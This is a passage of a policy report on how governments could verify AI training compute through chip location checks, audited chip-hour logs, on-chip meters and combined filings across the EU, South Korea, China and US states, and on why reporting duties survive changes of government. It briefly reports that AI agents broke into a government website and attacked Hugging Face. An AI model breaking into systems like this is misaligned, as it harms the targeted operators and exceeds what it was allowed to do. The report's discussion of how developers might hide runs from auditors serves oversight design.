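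The case of Megaspeed, a Singaporean data-centre company, shows how long the work takes without such tools. Megaspeed was a major Nvidia customer and faced allegations that it helped provide restricted chips to China. According to New York Times reporting summarised by Lau and colleagues, Commerce agents investigated it for suspected smuggling for months before the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025. Commerce did not restrict the company's access to American goods until 23 November 2026.

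### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the House in May 2025, would require such checks for exported AI chips. A House committee approved it 42 to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025). By 4 December 2026 it had passed the last stage of negotiations for inclusion in the annual defence bill, with what Eastland's sources called minimal changes, but Congress had not yet passed the bill.

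The details below come from Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, the text that Representative Bill Huizenga of Michigan offered for the defence bill in June. The final version may differ. Within a year of enactment, Commerce would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on AI data-centre chips that go abroad or change hands there. A mechanism could be:

- periodic inspections or inventories at the approved site;
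- regular statements by an American company, or another entity that Commerce trusts, that it can account for all the chips;
- a delay-based location check;
- another method that gives Commerce significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chips.

The most important provision for a compute registry would allow, but not require, Commerce to keep a record of exported chips, with the location and current end user of each, and to make anyone in the supply chain provide the information. That would come close to a chip registry for every country except the United States, because the text says that nothing in it directs Commerce to apply the requirements to chips inside the country. If the example developer trained its model in Texas, the American government would learn nothing more about the run because of the Act.

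Rehman (2026) argues in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the record should be compulsory. She has no legal background and was reading an earlier version, but the June text also lets Commerce decide whether to require it. She also objects that "periodic" inspections needn't be random, so an operator could move incriminating equipment off site before the auditors arrive. She calculates that stronger mechanisms might not become compulsory until about four years after enactment, because Commerce would have two years to study them and two more to require them.

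The technical objection came mainly from the chip industry. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could implement the measures, though they never put this in writing (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). On 30 November, Eastland reports, Nvidia announced that it would require specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track the location of processors for government audits. That announcement makes it hard to argue that location checks can't work at all.

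Location checks may not work well against a determined smuggler. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from a Georgetown University research centre, warns that they have significant shortcomings that have received too little attention. It judges a central delay-based system, backed by physical inspections, the most robust and feasible approach. Such a system would produce leads for investigators and raise smugglers' costs. The report recommends that a certified third party run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest, and that a single body track where each chip belongs, even after it has changed owners several times.

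IAPS estimates a software system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years, while CSET calls the cost feasible but "non-trivial". Either way, the cost is probably small compared with the value of the chips, since the 8,000 that went to Russia were worth $300 million.

The commercial worry is that foreign customers will distrust chips that respond to an American server. Nvidia says it wants no backdoors, kill switches or spyware in its products. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign page supporting the bill, says the Act explicitly forbids them. That overstates the June text, which says only that nothing in it may be read as directing Commerce to require a kill switch or other mechanism that hinders the chip. Commerce could waive the requirements if they both unduly burdened American competitiveness and foreign chips outside the rules were plentiful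 enough.

Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* raises an objection that matters more for monitoring, which is that a chip's location doesn't show who is using it. A chip in a Singapore server could be serving an American company's customers, or it could belong to a training cluster that an intermediary with ties to China controls. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that Chinese companies get about a fifth of their AI computing by renting it abroad. Many of those chips are where the seller sent them and would pass every location check. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* treats a chip's location, its user and its use as three separate things to verify, and the Act deals mainly with location.

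### Logs that account for every chip-hour

The developer's own systems hold the best evidence of use. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies record everything their chips do and have an auditor check the totals. They want to verify a slowdown in which companies move chips away from making models more capable, but the same records could test a declared training figure. The proposal, published on 17 November 2026, has four steps:

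1. The company logs every piece of work with its chip-hours, type of chip and time. For research jobs, it also records who owns the job and which code and data it used. For inference, it records the model and the number of tokens.
2. It converts the hours into a common unit, such as H100-hours, and sorts the work with a mixture of AI classifiers and human reviewers. It also estimates how much computing stood idle.
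3. It publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, with its method, its estimated error and any discrepancies that the auditor couldn't resolve. It describes a random sample of projects, for example 30, that it classed as unrelated to capabilities.
4. An outside auditor verifies the disclosure.

In one illustration, 64 percent of a company's computing goes to research that improves capabilities, 21 percent to serving customers, 4 percent to classifiers that detect misuse and 4 percent to other research, while 7 percent is idle. An authority that received figures like these would learn how a company divides its chips between training and customers, which no electricity meter or sales record can show.

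The log would also record computing that filings easily miss, such as the attempts a model generates during reinforcement learning and the production of synthetic data. It would also record whether the output of customer use feeds into later training. But the fields for a research job don't include the name of the model it contributes to. An auditor would have to reconstruct that from the code, the data and the links between jobs, so a log meant for checking training compute should include a column for the model's name.

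An auditor would also need firm rules on which computation to count. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, warn that technical ambiguities could create loopholes, and propose seven principles to make the accounting harder to game and more consistent across companies. The Commission lets developers leave out calculations repeated to save memory, but these alone can change a total by a third, so two careful auditors could reach different figures from the same log.

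Dean and Larsen accept that their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown. They argue that additional measures could keep the error at about 6 percent even if companies were under strong pressure to cheat, but they would still have to prove this in a working company. The estimate assumes that the log covers all the chips a company uses, including any it rents elsewhere, and that reviewers can tell capability research from other work, a distinction Dean and Larsen admit is hard to define. They also want companies to make disclosures through a channel with penalties for false statements. A company could start with the safety framework that California requires and later use financial disclosures or report under a dedicated regulation.

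An error of 6 percent is much smaller than the 30 percent margin the Commission allows, but it is still large enough to hide a model's training run. If the figure applies to all of a company's computing, then at a company with 100,000 H100s it covers 6,000 chips. In a year at 40 percent utilisation, those chips could perform 7.5 × 10^25 operations, several times the European threshold. At a company with a million H100s, the same percentage could hide a run well above 10^26. Audits therefore have to become more precise as companies grow, or auditors have to look for large runs directly.

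Confidentiality is a bigger obstacle than cost. Companies already schedule and track jobs on expensive hardware, but the log would describe a developer's research in more detail than any existing filing. Illinois's new audits might give auditors a reason to be on site, but they don't need the log to check a safety framework, so a state would have to ask for it.

### How ready the hardware checks are

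A company has a reason to falsify its software logs, and it runs the machines that write them. A meter inside the chip would be harder to falsify. Ansari's review rates 20 hardware-level mechanisms from "currently deployable" to "speculative", based on published research rather than his own tests. The ratings fall quickly as the mechanisms get more precise.

Cloud billing and usage records can be used now, but they cover one provider at a time. Power monitoring can already be used to spot large loads, but it needs more engineering before it can identify AI work. Programs that recognise training from patterns in power, network traffic and chip activity have reached 95 percent accuracy across ten model designs. Ansari considers them usable where operators cooperate, but nobody has systematically tested them on operators who disguise their work. Their accuracy also falls when a training run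 spans several providers.

Even a classifier that is 95 percent accurate produces many false alarms when training runs are rare. Suppose a provider has 2,000 large jobs, of which 100 are training, and the classifier is equally accurate on both kinds. It correctly flags 95 of the 100 training jobs, but also wrongly flags 95 of the other 1,900. Half of the flagged jobs would be false alarms, which is tolerable if an official follows up with a question, but not if a flag leads straight to a penalty.

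Counting operations on the chip itself still requires research and development. H100s already contain counters for operations, memory use and power, and the cheapest design would adapt them. Ansari thinks this would be the weakest option against a hostile owner, because engineers built the counters for debugging and anyone with access to the firmware can reach them. A second design spreads up to 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, each counting down a usage allowance. The blocks would take up less than 1 percent of an H100, but an attacker could reach them physically. A third design puts a separate "guarantee processor" in a sealed enclosure, where it inspects everything that goes in and out. This processor is easier to protect, but it creates a single point of failure. Nobody has published how much it would slow the chip down.

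Ansari suggests adapted counters for domestic rules where companies cooperate, and sealed processors where the stakes are higher. He argues that a seal that reliably shows tampering would be enough, since nuclear inspectors work to a similar standard. The Chip Security Act probably won't speed this up much, because its June text doesn't direct Commerce to require location checks that involve physical changes to hardware.

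### What the records cover together

An authority can combine the other sources without waiting for on-chip meters, and they work better together than alone. In the example, 100,000 chips running for 1,440 hours provide 144 million chip-hours. The sales records confirm the number of chips, and the log has to account for every chip-hour. If the log lists 130 million chip-hours of training and 14 million idle, an auditor can check the idle hours against the electricity record, because unused chips draw much less power. To hide a run, the developer would therefore have to describe it as some other heavy use. If it claimed that half the cluster served customers, an auditor would look for the customers' payments.

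| Record | Part of a self-report it can test | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity meter | Size and place of a site, and dates if someone reads it often | Purpose, user and exact FLOP |
| EU energy database | Whether the list of sites is complete | Individual runs, since it holds yearly totals |
| Grid agreements, permits and images | Existence and maximum size of a site | Smaller clusters and actual use |
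| Chip sales records | Maximum FLOP | Resale, smuggling and utilisation |
| Location checks | Whether exported chips are where they should be | Who uses them, and all chips in the United States |
| Cloud provider's bill | Customer and chip-hours | Developers with their own chips, and customers who use several providers |
| Audited log | Purpose, and the split between training and other work | Chips outside the log, and jobs under a false label |

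With all of these checks in place, a large developer at a known site would find it difficult to hide most of a big run. It could still give a false utilisation figure and understate the total by perhaps a fifth, unless the auditor could examine the training software. An error of that size is serious when a model is close to a threshold, but minor if the authority wants to know where large-scale computing happens.

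Computing that never enters the reporting system remains the bigger problem. Someone with a few thousand smuggled chips, or with chips from a supplier that doesn't answer American or European questions, can install them in an existing industrial building with its own power supply. Regulators then have no filing to check, the electricity use looks ordinary, and auditors don't know whom to visit. Location checks might show that the chips had left their original site, but not where they went.

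## Combining records from different jurisdictions

A company that trains one large model may have to file with authorities in Brussels, New York, Sacramento and Seoul, while its chip supplier reports to Washington. No office receives all of these filings. To combine them, officials would need to identify which records describe the same training run and have legal authority to share them.

### South Korea's three tests

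South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It has a compute threshold, but exceeding it isn't enough to create a duty. As 김 (2026), in *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산*, explains, Article 32 covers a system only if it passes three tests:

- its cumulative training compute is at least 10^26 operations;
- it uses the most advanced AI technology;
- it could have a broad and serious effect on life, physical safety or fundamental rights.

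The developer of such a system must assess and reduce its risks, prepare for incidents, and send the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. According to Eichen's *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, the developer has three months to file after determining that the system passes the tests, and one month to report new risks or a change that increases the risk. It must report a safety incident within 24 hours. The ministry can request data and conduct inspections, so on paper it can check filings better than New York can through its registry.

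The ministry may have had little to check so far, because in January 2026 the government believed that no existing model, Korean or foreign, met the criteria, according to The Korea Herald's *Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. Yet California had begun applying its law to developers above 10^26 operations three weeks earlier, and New York later told OpenAI and Anthropic to register as such developers. Either the Korean government lacked good compute estimates, or the other two Korean tests excluded models that the American laws cover. The absence of models from Korean records therefore isn't evidence that nobody has trained one with that much compute.

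Companies also risk little by filing late, because the government promised at least a year without investigations or penalties, and the maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000). The ministry does at least know which companies to ask. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea becomes 1st nation to enact comprehensive law on safe AI usage* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Google were large enough to be required to appoint a local representative, a duty that depends on revenue or users rather than compute.

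The Korean threshold is a total of 10^26 operations, as 김 and the US government's International Trade Administration both describe it. Eichen and Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* instead give it as 10^26 operations per second, a speed that would take about 100 billion H100s to reach. An analyst who built a comparison from legal summaries could easily copy this mistake.

### How common compute thresholds are

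Few other governments count operations. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) covers economies that matter to AI policy but have no frontier developer, including the European Union, the United Kingdom, Japan, India, Brazil and Kenya. Five researchers read the original laws, guidance, strategies and bills published by 30 July 2026, and outside experts checked the results for each jurisdiction. The researchers recorded an absence only after a completed search found nothing.

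Of the 101 relevant documents found, 42 define general-purpose AI or a close equivalent such as generative AI. Seventeen of the 20 jurisdictions have at least one such definition. In 15 of those, a model is covered if it matches a written description or produces a certain kind of content. Only the EU and South Korea also use a numerical threshold, and both can designate individual models as well. France and Germany are counted among the 15 because of their domestic texts, but the EU threshold applies there too.

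The researchers chose the sample deliberately, so the proportion doesn't hold for the whole world. They also looked only for provisions on risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incidents. A country could require data centres to report their electricity use, or importers to report AI chips, and the survey would have missed it. The survey therefore shows that compute thresholds are rare in rules about models, but gives little evidence of what governments know about hardware.

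The scarcity of filings is a more discouraging result for anyone hoping to combine them. Only 22 percent of the provisions are in binding law, and fewer than a quarter of the provisions on risk assessment require anyone to share the assessment with a named authority.

Australia may soon collect such records too. 김 reports that its government plans a frontier AI law with independent evaluations, compulsory incident reports and a new regulator. In September, OpenAI had told the government that OpenAI's agents had broken into a government website, and the government thought the company had disclosed too little. Australia hasn't yet decided which companies the law will cover. If the only criterion were 10^26 operations, Australia's records would match those of the American states better than South Korea's do.

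### China's filing systems

China has far more filings than any of these jurisdictions, with thousands of entries on its published lists, but its Cyberspace Administration collects them to control what the public sees. Since March 2022, companies have had to file recommendation algorithms that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, normally within ten working days of launch. Later rules added algorithms that generate or alter content. A filing includes the provider's name, the type of algorithm, its use and a self-assessment.

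A second system covers generative AI services for the public, under measures in force since August 2023. Before launch, the provider must submit a security assessment, which mainly covers the training data and whether the model gives forbidden answers. The administration had listed 302 services by the end of 2024, and the list has grown since. A public entry gives the model, the company, its province and the filing date.

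Neither list works as a compute register, because the duty to file doesn't depend on a model's size. A company that fine-tunes a small open model into a public chatbot may have to file, while a laboratory that uses 10^26 operations to train a model for its own research doesn't. Several entries may also be based on the same pre-trained model. The confidential application for a generative service apparently has a question about the computing resources used in training, so officials may hold some useful figures, but these aren't on the public list. Belfield mentions a draft Chinese AI law that would have tied extra scrutiny to training compute. A system based on that draft would have been much closer to the European one.

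### The OECD's common form

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, has a single reporting form for companies from different countries, which the legal regimes lack. The form is part of a voluntary framework the OECD launched in February 2025 for developers to report how they follow the code of conduct from the Hiroshima Process, a G7 initiative on AI. About 20 organisations, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, took part in the first round, and the OECD published their answers.

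The questionnaire's seven parts cover risks, security, transparency, governance, the labelling of AI content, research and wider public benefits, but none is about computing power. Schwab and colleagues note that the Hiroshima Process applies to "the most advanced AI systems" without setting a numerical threshold, so companies largely decide for themselves whether it covers them.

The OECD could add a question about the training compute of each company's largest model. Companies wouldn't have to answer. Many would object to publishing the figure, but a range such as "10^26 to 10^27" would reveal little beyond what outside researchers already estimate. Governments could then copy the question into their own compulsory forms.

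### The filings side by side

The table compares the main filings by what an authority can expect to receive.

| | EU notification | New York registration and summaries | South Korean safety filing | China's generative AI filing | US export rule of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Yes | Yes, with its owners | Yes | Yes, as provider of the service | Only if it is a party to a chip shipment or licence |
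| Model | Yes | Not in the registration | Yes, as a "system" | Yes | No |
| Compute | Total FLOP and method | Only that it exceeds 10^26 | At least 10^26, but it is unclear whether the filing gives a figure | Not published | Speed of the chips, in TPP |
| Site | No | Office addresses only | No known requirement | Company's province | Destination abroad |
| Chips | Only if the estimate uses them | No | No known requirement | Not published | Type and number |
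| Customer renting the chips | No | No | No | No | Mostly in companies' own records |
| Timing | Within two weeks of knowing that the model will pass the threshold | By 1 January 2027, then every two years, with quarterly summaries | Within three months of determining that the tests are met | Before launch | Before shipment, or monthly for some shipments |
| Confidentiality | Confidential, with a public list of models still to come | Company names public, summaries confidential | Goes to the ministry, with no known public list | Short entry public, application confidential | Confidential |

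Only the European filing gives a model's total compute, and only the American export filings show where chips are. No record links the two, so even an official with access to every file would have to guess which chips trained which model.

How often a run appears depends on who trains it and where they sell it. Take the run of 2.05 × 10^26 FLOP from the earlier example:

- If a large American company trains the model in Texas and sells it worldwide, the Commission receives the compute figure, New York has the company's name, and South Korea may receive a safety filing. Nobody receives the site.
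- If the same company uses an American-owned data centre in Malaysia, BIS may also have a shipment report for the chips. Washington then has the hardware and Brussels the FLOP, with nothing to connect them.
- If a start-up with little revenue trains the model in Texas and sells it only in Europe, the notification in Brussels may be the only filing an authority receives.
- If the start-up keeps the model for its own research, the run probably appears nowhere unless there is an incident.
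- If a Chinese company trains the model on Chinese chips for a chatbot it offers at home, the only record is in the Cyberspace Administration's files.

A researcher who added up the entries would therefore count the first run up to three times and miss the fourth. A smaller run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP would be above the European threshold but below the American and Korean ones, so the Commission would have no foreign filing to compare with the European one.

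### Why the records are hard to match

The European Commission asks for a notification for each model, while Korean law refers to systems. A developer that builds a chatbot and a coding agent on one model may therefore owe one European notification and two Korean filings. Confusion between models and systems is widespread. Of the 52 definitions that Schwab and colleagues collected, half describe a model, four describe a system in the European sense, and most of the others are unclear on this point.

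Modified models cause a similar problem. The EU's one-third test is based on training compute, but in South Korea, according to Eichen, a modification can count if it involves a third or more of the parameters. Suppose a company fine-tunes the trillion-parameter model from the earlier example on a billion tokens and adjusts every parameter. That takes 6 × 10^21 FLOP, about 0.003 percent of the original compute. The company would be far below the EU limit but might be treated as the developer in South Korea, so the two authorities could then list different developers for the same model.

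The compute figures for the same model can differ as well. Suppose a developer spends 9 × 10^25 FLOP on training and another 2 × 10^25 on generating synthetic data. Under the European rules, the total is 1.1 × 10^26. The Korean threshold covers computation used for training, and it isn't clear whether this includes generating the data. If it doesn't, the model is under the Korean threshold.

Measurement methods add to the difference. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* describes draft Korean guidelines with three methods: theoretical estimates, statistical estimates and hardware logs. The Commission accepts a 30 percent error. If South Korea did the same, two honest filings for the 2.05 × 10^26 run could give 1.4 × 10^26 and 2.7 × 10^26. An official who saw those numbers without a model name would probably assume they came from different runs.

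A common identifier would solve much of the problem of combining records. Companies already have one, the legal entity identifier that banks and financial regulators use, but training runs and computing sites have no equivalent. The first authority to receive notice of a training run could issue a number for it, and the developer could repeat that number in every later filing, including those for products built on the model. The number alone would reveal nothing about the run. It would work only for reported runs, but those are the ones that officials would otherwise count twice.

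Companies may not want their filings to match, however. Schwab and colleagues cite an argument that AI developers can easily comply differently in each market, because they can sell the same model everywhere and change only the documents. A developer can give the Commission a full account and another government the legal minimum, which saves work and makes contradictions between the filings harder to find.

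Secrecy law also makes records harder to combine. Filings contain trade secrets that authorities promise to protect, but a promise made under one country's law doesn't automatically bind an office in another. The EU's AI Act allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with foreign regulators only under an arrangement that guarantees adequate protection. No such arrangement for model notifications is known to exist with South Korea or any American state. New York may also need Congress's consent for a binding agreement with a foreign government.

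The authorities could start by exchanging only a list of run numbers, developers, dates and broad compute ranges, which would be enough to find duplicates and gaps. If the Korean ministry saw that the Commission had listed a run missing from its own records, it could ask the developer for the details directly.

### Sharing among American states

Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that New York use an existing financial regulators' platform to send confidential safety reports securely to other states. The idea suits New York because its AI office is part of the Department of Financial Services. State financial regulators are also used to shared systems, such as the Nationwide Multistate Licensing System, through which a company can apply for licences in several states.

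The most valuable documents to share would be those on models the public never sees. Narayan points out that companies often run more advanced models internally than they release, sometimes with fewer safeguards, and that most of the OpenAI agents in the July attack on Hugging Face were instances of an unreleased research model. Without these documents, officials in a state that has no AI law of its own would learn about such models from the news.

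Commentators disagree about how well the state laws fit together. The Carnegie Endowment says New York's law harmonises directly with California's, while the Center for Data Innovation's *New York's AI Safety Law Claims National Alignment but Delivers Fragmentation* (2026) argues that two laws for the same risks produce "more friction, not more coherence". For sharing records, the laws' common thresholds matter more than their different deadlines, because officials can put both states' reports on the same incident into one file. Companies do face friction, but sharing might reduce it if one state agreed to accept a copy of the report filed with the other.

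The strongest objection is that California's filings go to the Office of Emergency Services, not a financial regulator. The National Law Review treats this as a basic difference between the two systems. For example, the federal law that protects confidential material in the licensing system provides for sharing with officials who oversee mortgages or financial services, so an emergency office may not qualify. If the office received reports without that protection, a developer could reasonably fear that a competitor would obtain them through a public-records request.

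This is a serious problem because many of the largest developers are in California. New York could instead share reports first with other states' financial regulators, but most of those regulators have no duties concerning AI and might not know what to do with them. A direct agreement between the New York and California offices would connect fewer states, but it would include the two that already receive filings.

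Developers may also put less in their reports if they expect more people to read them. The National Law Review warns them that the Department of Financial Services has a reputation for aggressive cybersecurity enforcement and may examine AI companies in the same way. Narayan's proposal concerns safety reports, so it would spread knowledge of risks but add nothing to anyone's records of chips or training sites, which New York would have to collect before it could share them.

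### From national rules to an international agency

Belfield's proposal is much larger. He wants governments to build on their domestic compute rules until an International AI Agency can harmonise and monitor them, somewhat as the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors nuclear materials. The new agency would also promote research and share the benefits of AI, which would give countries without large developers a reason to join.

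He proposes a gradual path in which government AI institutes first test the most capable models, then strengthen their international network and agree on safeguards through AI summits. The agency would begin to monitor compliance only after that, and would try out audits and inspections of data centres last. This order is sensible because inspectors can't check a rule that governments haven't agreed on, and early joint tests would show whether governments can work together.

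One method he describes would let an auditor check for hidden training without reading a company's code. The auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is computing. If an operator declared 20,000 of its 100,000 chips idle, and half of the supposedly idle chips that the auditor challenged failed to answer, the auditor would have good reason to visit.

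Access to chips would be the main incentive. Under Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without a certified system of regulation couldn't import the most advanced chips. The agreement would start with unique identifiers and a registry for those chips, and later add random audits of who holds them. The registry would provide the link between hardware and filings missing from the table above.

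The strongest objection is that the United States would have to give other countries a say over AI development on its territory. Schwab and colleagues summarise Anton Leicht's argument that international rules cannot bind a federal government that treats control over domestic AI as a strategic necessity. They also cite a prediction from a Chatham House analysis that meaningful coordination will come only after a cross-border AI crisis, and only where it can build on existing institutions.

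Events since Belfield wrote in 2024 support the objection more than his optimism. The American reporting duties that his path starts with are gone, and the United States now restricts chip exports to particular countries rather than using them to reward good regulation. Without American support, an agency would lose its best incentive and most of the companies it was meant to oversee. The attacks of summer 2026 crossed borders, but governments have so far responded mainly with national measures.

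The objection is weaker against the early, less demanding parts of the plan. Schwab and colleagues doubt that middle powers acting individually can write treaties that constrain the leading laboratories, but think they can build the practical systems to support such treaties. The EU and South Korea are the obvious pair to start, since each already has a binding duty and a compute threshold. They could agree on a common reporting form, a shared way to number training runs and protection for each other's files without waiting for the United States or China. The arrangement would cover American and Chinese developers' qualifying models if they were sold in both markets, but not models kept at home.

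## Keeping a reporting duty alive through a change of government

The European Union and South Korea can build up shared records only if both keep their reporting duties when governments change. South Korea's AI Basic Act has already survived one such change. The National Assembly passed it in December 2024, the presidency went to the other main party in June 2025, and the Act took effect on schedule in January 2026. In the United States, the reporting duty created in 2023 ended on the first day of a new presidency. Political scientists have studied why some policies survive such changes, mostly by looking at welfare programmes and economic reforms, and much of what they found also applies to reporting duties.

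### Why some policies last

*When Effect Becomes Cause* (Pierson, 1993) reviewed research on policy feedback, the ways a policy changes later politics. A policy can create its own supporters, as when Congress made pensions for Civil War veterans more generous and the veterans organised to demand further increases. It can also create opponents, as in the early 1970s, when new American regulations applied to many industries at once and companies formed or revived organisations to lobby together across industries.

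Carrying out a policy also gives officials experience that makes some later policies easier. Sweden entered the Great Depression with public works programmes and could expand them into a wider job-creation policy. Britain had offices for paying unemployment benefit, which were better suited to increasing those payments. Pierson expects this effect mainly where a policy requires intrusive and complicated supervision, because officials then learn specialised skills. By that reasoning, an AI office would gain expertise worth keeping if it audited chip-hours, but very little if it only stored company addresses.

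People also make plans that depend on a policy, which makes it harder to reverse. Pierson calls this "lock-in". American workers pay for the pensions of people who have already retired, so a switch to private savings would make one generation pay for its parents' retirement as well as its own. Pierson thinks this is partly why President Reagan could not restructure public pensions. Britain's earnings-related scheme was less mature, and Margaret Thatcher's government shifted provision towards private pensions. Lock-in is more likely where set-up costs are high, people improve with practice, and each person gains from doing what others do. Pierson warned, however, that most of the evidence was illustrative cases and that nobody knew how common these effects were.

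Reporting duties start with a disadvantage, because they burden a few companies every year and benefit a public that hardly notices them. In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), Patashnik tracked reforms with similarly scattered beneficiaries after they were enacted, in areas such as taxes, farm subsidies and airlines. The ones that lasted broke up the old alliances around a policy and changed what companies wanted. In airline deregulation, for example, Congress abolished the board that had controlled fares and routes, and new airlines built businesses on the right to compete. A later government would have had to recreate the board against their opposition. Kelman's *How to sustain reforms* (2008) draws a similar lesson from the book, that reforms last best when they change institutions or the way governments make policy.

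New policies are the most vulnerable. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, Patashnik cites a study which found that a federal programme has a 4 to 5 percent chance of being changed or ended in each of its first ten years. At that rate, between 34 and 40 percent would be changed or ended within the decade. He also cites evidence that Congress is more likely to repeal laws that one party passed alone. *How long do policy changes matter*, a summary of a paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a longer estimate, with a policy's half-life at about 50 years, but it also finds that the risk falls after the first few decades. All the compute-based reporting duties in force in December 2026 are less than 18 months old.

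### Six questions to ask of a reporting duty

This research suggests a short test:

1. **Legal rank.** Who can end the duty or exempt companies from it, and who else would have to agree?
2. **Funded office.** Does an office have its own staff and money to receive the filings?
3. **Users.** Does anyone outside that office rely on the data enough to complain if it stops?
4. **Sunk costs.** Have companies paid for systems that would lose value if the duty ended?
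5. **Second jurisdiction.** Does another government ask the same companies for the same information?
6. **Cross-party purpose.** Does more than one party want what the duty is for?

The first question is about how easily a hostile government could end the duty, and the others are mostly about whether it would want to and who would object. The answers can't be added up into a score, because a president can revoke an executive order in a day even if the other five answers are favourable.

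### Four reporting systems outside AI

The US Congress created the **Toxics Release Inventory** in 1986, two years after a gas leak from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. Plants that handle listed chemicals above set quantities must tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) every year how much they release. The first reports covered 1987. About 21,000 plants now report, and the list has grown from just over 300 chemicals to about 800.

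The law requires the EPA to put the data in a public database, so residents, journalists and investors can look up individual plants. In 1988, before the first national figures were published, the chemical company Monsanto promised to cut its toxic air emissions by 90 percent. Public users also helped defend the reporting when the Bush administration tried to reduce it. Plants below a certain waste limit could file a short form without quantities, and in December 2006 the EPA raised that limit for most chemicals from 500 pounds a year to 5,000. A dozen states sued, and Congress reversed the change in a spending act in March 2009.

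The inventory does well on all six questions, including the one about a second jurisdiction, because states such as New Jersey and Massachusetts collect similar data. But the law lets plants estimate their releases and doesn't require them to install measuring equipment. The inventory has lasted almost 40 years and is widely used, but it still depends on self-reports.

The US register of company owners shows that a statute can give much less protection than it seems to. The Corporate Transparency Act became law on 1 January 2021, when Congress overrode President Trump's veto of the annual defence act that contained it. It requires companies to tell FinCEN, the Treasury's financial-crimes bureau, who owns or controls them. According to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026), reporting began on 1 January 2024 and covered tens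 of millions of companies.

The duty lasted less than 15 months for American companies. The bureau exempted them with an interim rule in March 2025 and made the exemption final in August 2026. Some foreign companies registered in the United States must still report their foreign owners. Foley Hoag's *FinCEN Finalizes Rule Eliminating Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements For U.S. Companies* (2026) notes that a foreign owner may be able to avoid the duty by forming an American company instead.

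Congress never repealed the Corporate Transparency Act, and a federal appeals court upheld it in December 2025, nine months after the Treasury had exempted most of the companies it covered. National Law Review's *Corporate Transparency Act Update* (2026) explains that the Act gives the Treasury wide authority to decide which kinds of companies are exempt. A later administration could therefore restore the duty with a new rule, but it wouldn't get the old records back, because FinCEN has announced that it will delete what American owners filed. The deletion covers information received before 11 February 2027, according to Mondaq's *FinCEN Ends Corporate Transparency Act Requirement For U.S. Persons* (2026).

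The company ownership register had few defenders. The public couldn't search it, so outsiders had little to lose if it ended. Most owners filed one short form, so they had no investment to protect. Large majorities overrode the veto, but they were voting on a whole defence act, and many of those legislators may not have cared about the register. Banks still have to ask corporate customers who owns them, because that duty is in a separate rule. Records that cloud providers keep about their customers might likewise outlast a government register of the same customers.

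Congress ordered the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program in a spending act that President George W. Bush signed in December 2007, and the EPA has data from 2010 onwards. More than 8,000 facilities have to report. In September 2025, the EPA proposed ending the duty for nearly all of them. Certain oil and gas operations would stay in the programme but not have to report again until 2034.

By November 2026, the EPA had not finished the repeal, so the reporting duty was still law, but the agency had no complete set of reports for 2025. It had twice postponed the deadline for those reports, from 31 March 2026 to 30 October and then to 10 March 2027, three weeks before the 2026 reports are due. The EPA said it needed time to consider over 50,000 comments and that its reporting software wasn't ready, according to National Law Review's *States Continue to Expand GHG Reporting as EPA Delays Federal Requirements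 Again* (2026). The agency has also reorganised the office that runs the programme and lost nearly a quarter of its total workforce. Two environmental groups have sued over the second delay.

This programme has defenders that the ownership register lacked. Businesses asked the EPA to keep all or part of it because the figures help them meet foreign governments' requirements and show that their products have low emissions, according to National Law Review's *With Federal Greenhouse Gas Reporting in Limbo, States Expand GHG Reporting* (2026). *Inside the Struggle to Dismantle America's Greenhouse Gas Data* (Santarsiero, 2026) reports that the oil and gas industry wants weaker methane reporting but also wants to save the federal system. Republican senator Kevin Cramer joined Democrat Sheldon Whitehouse in asking the EPA to withdraw the proposal.

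States have continued to collect some of the data. Colorado's programme had relied on the EPA's software. When the software wasn't ready, the state made its own forms and kept its October deadline. State programmes can also be delayed. New York adopted a separate reporting programme in December 2025 (Greenberg Traurig, *DEC Finalizes Mandatory Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program Regulations*, 2025), but it has since said that it won't enforce the first deadline, June 2027, until the end of that year.

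The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in April 1997 and has 193 member states. Each government collects declarations from its chemical industry and sends them to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague, whose inspectors visit some of the declared plants. The duties increase with quantity. For one group of chemicals with large commercial uses, a plant that makes more than 30 tonnes a year must be declared, and one that makes more than 200 tonnes can be inspected. Before the pandemic, inspectors made 241 industry visits a year.

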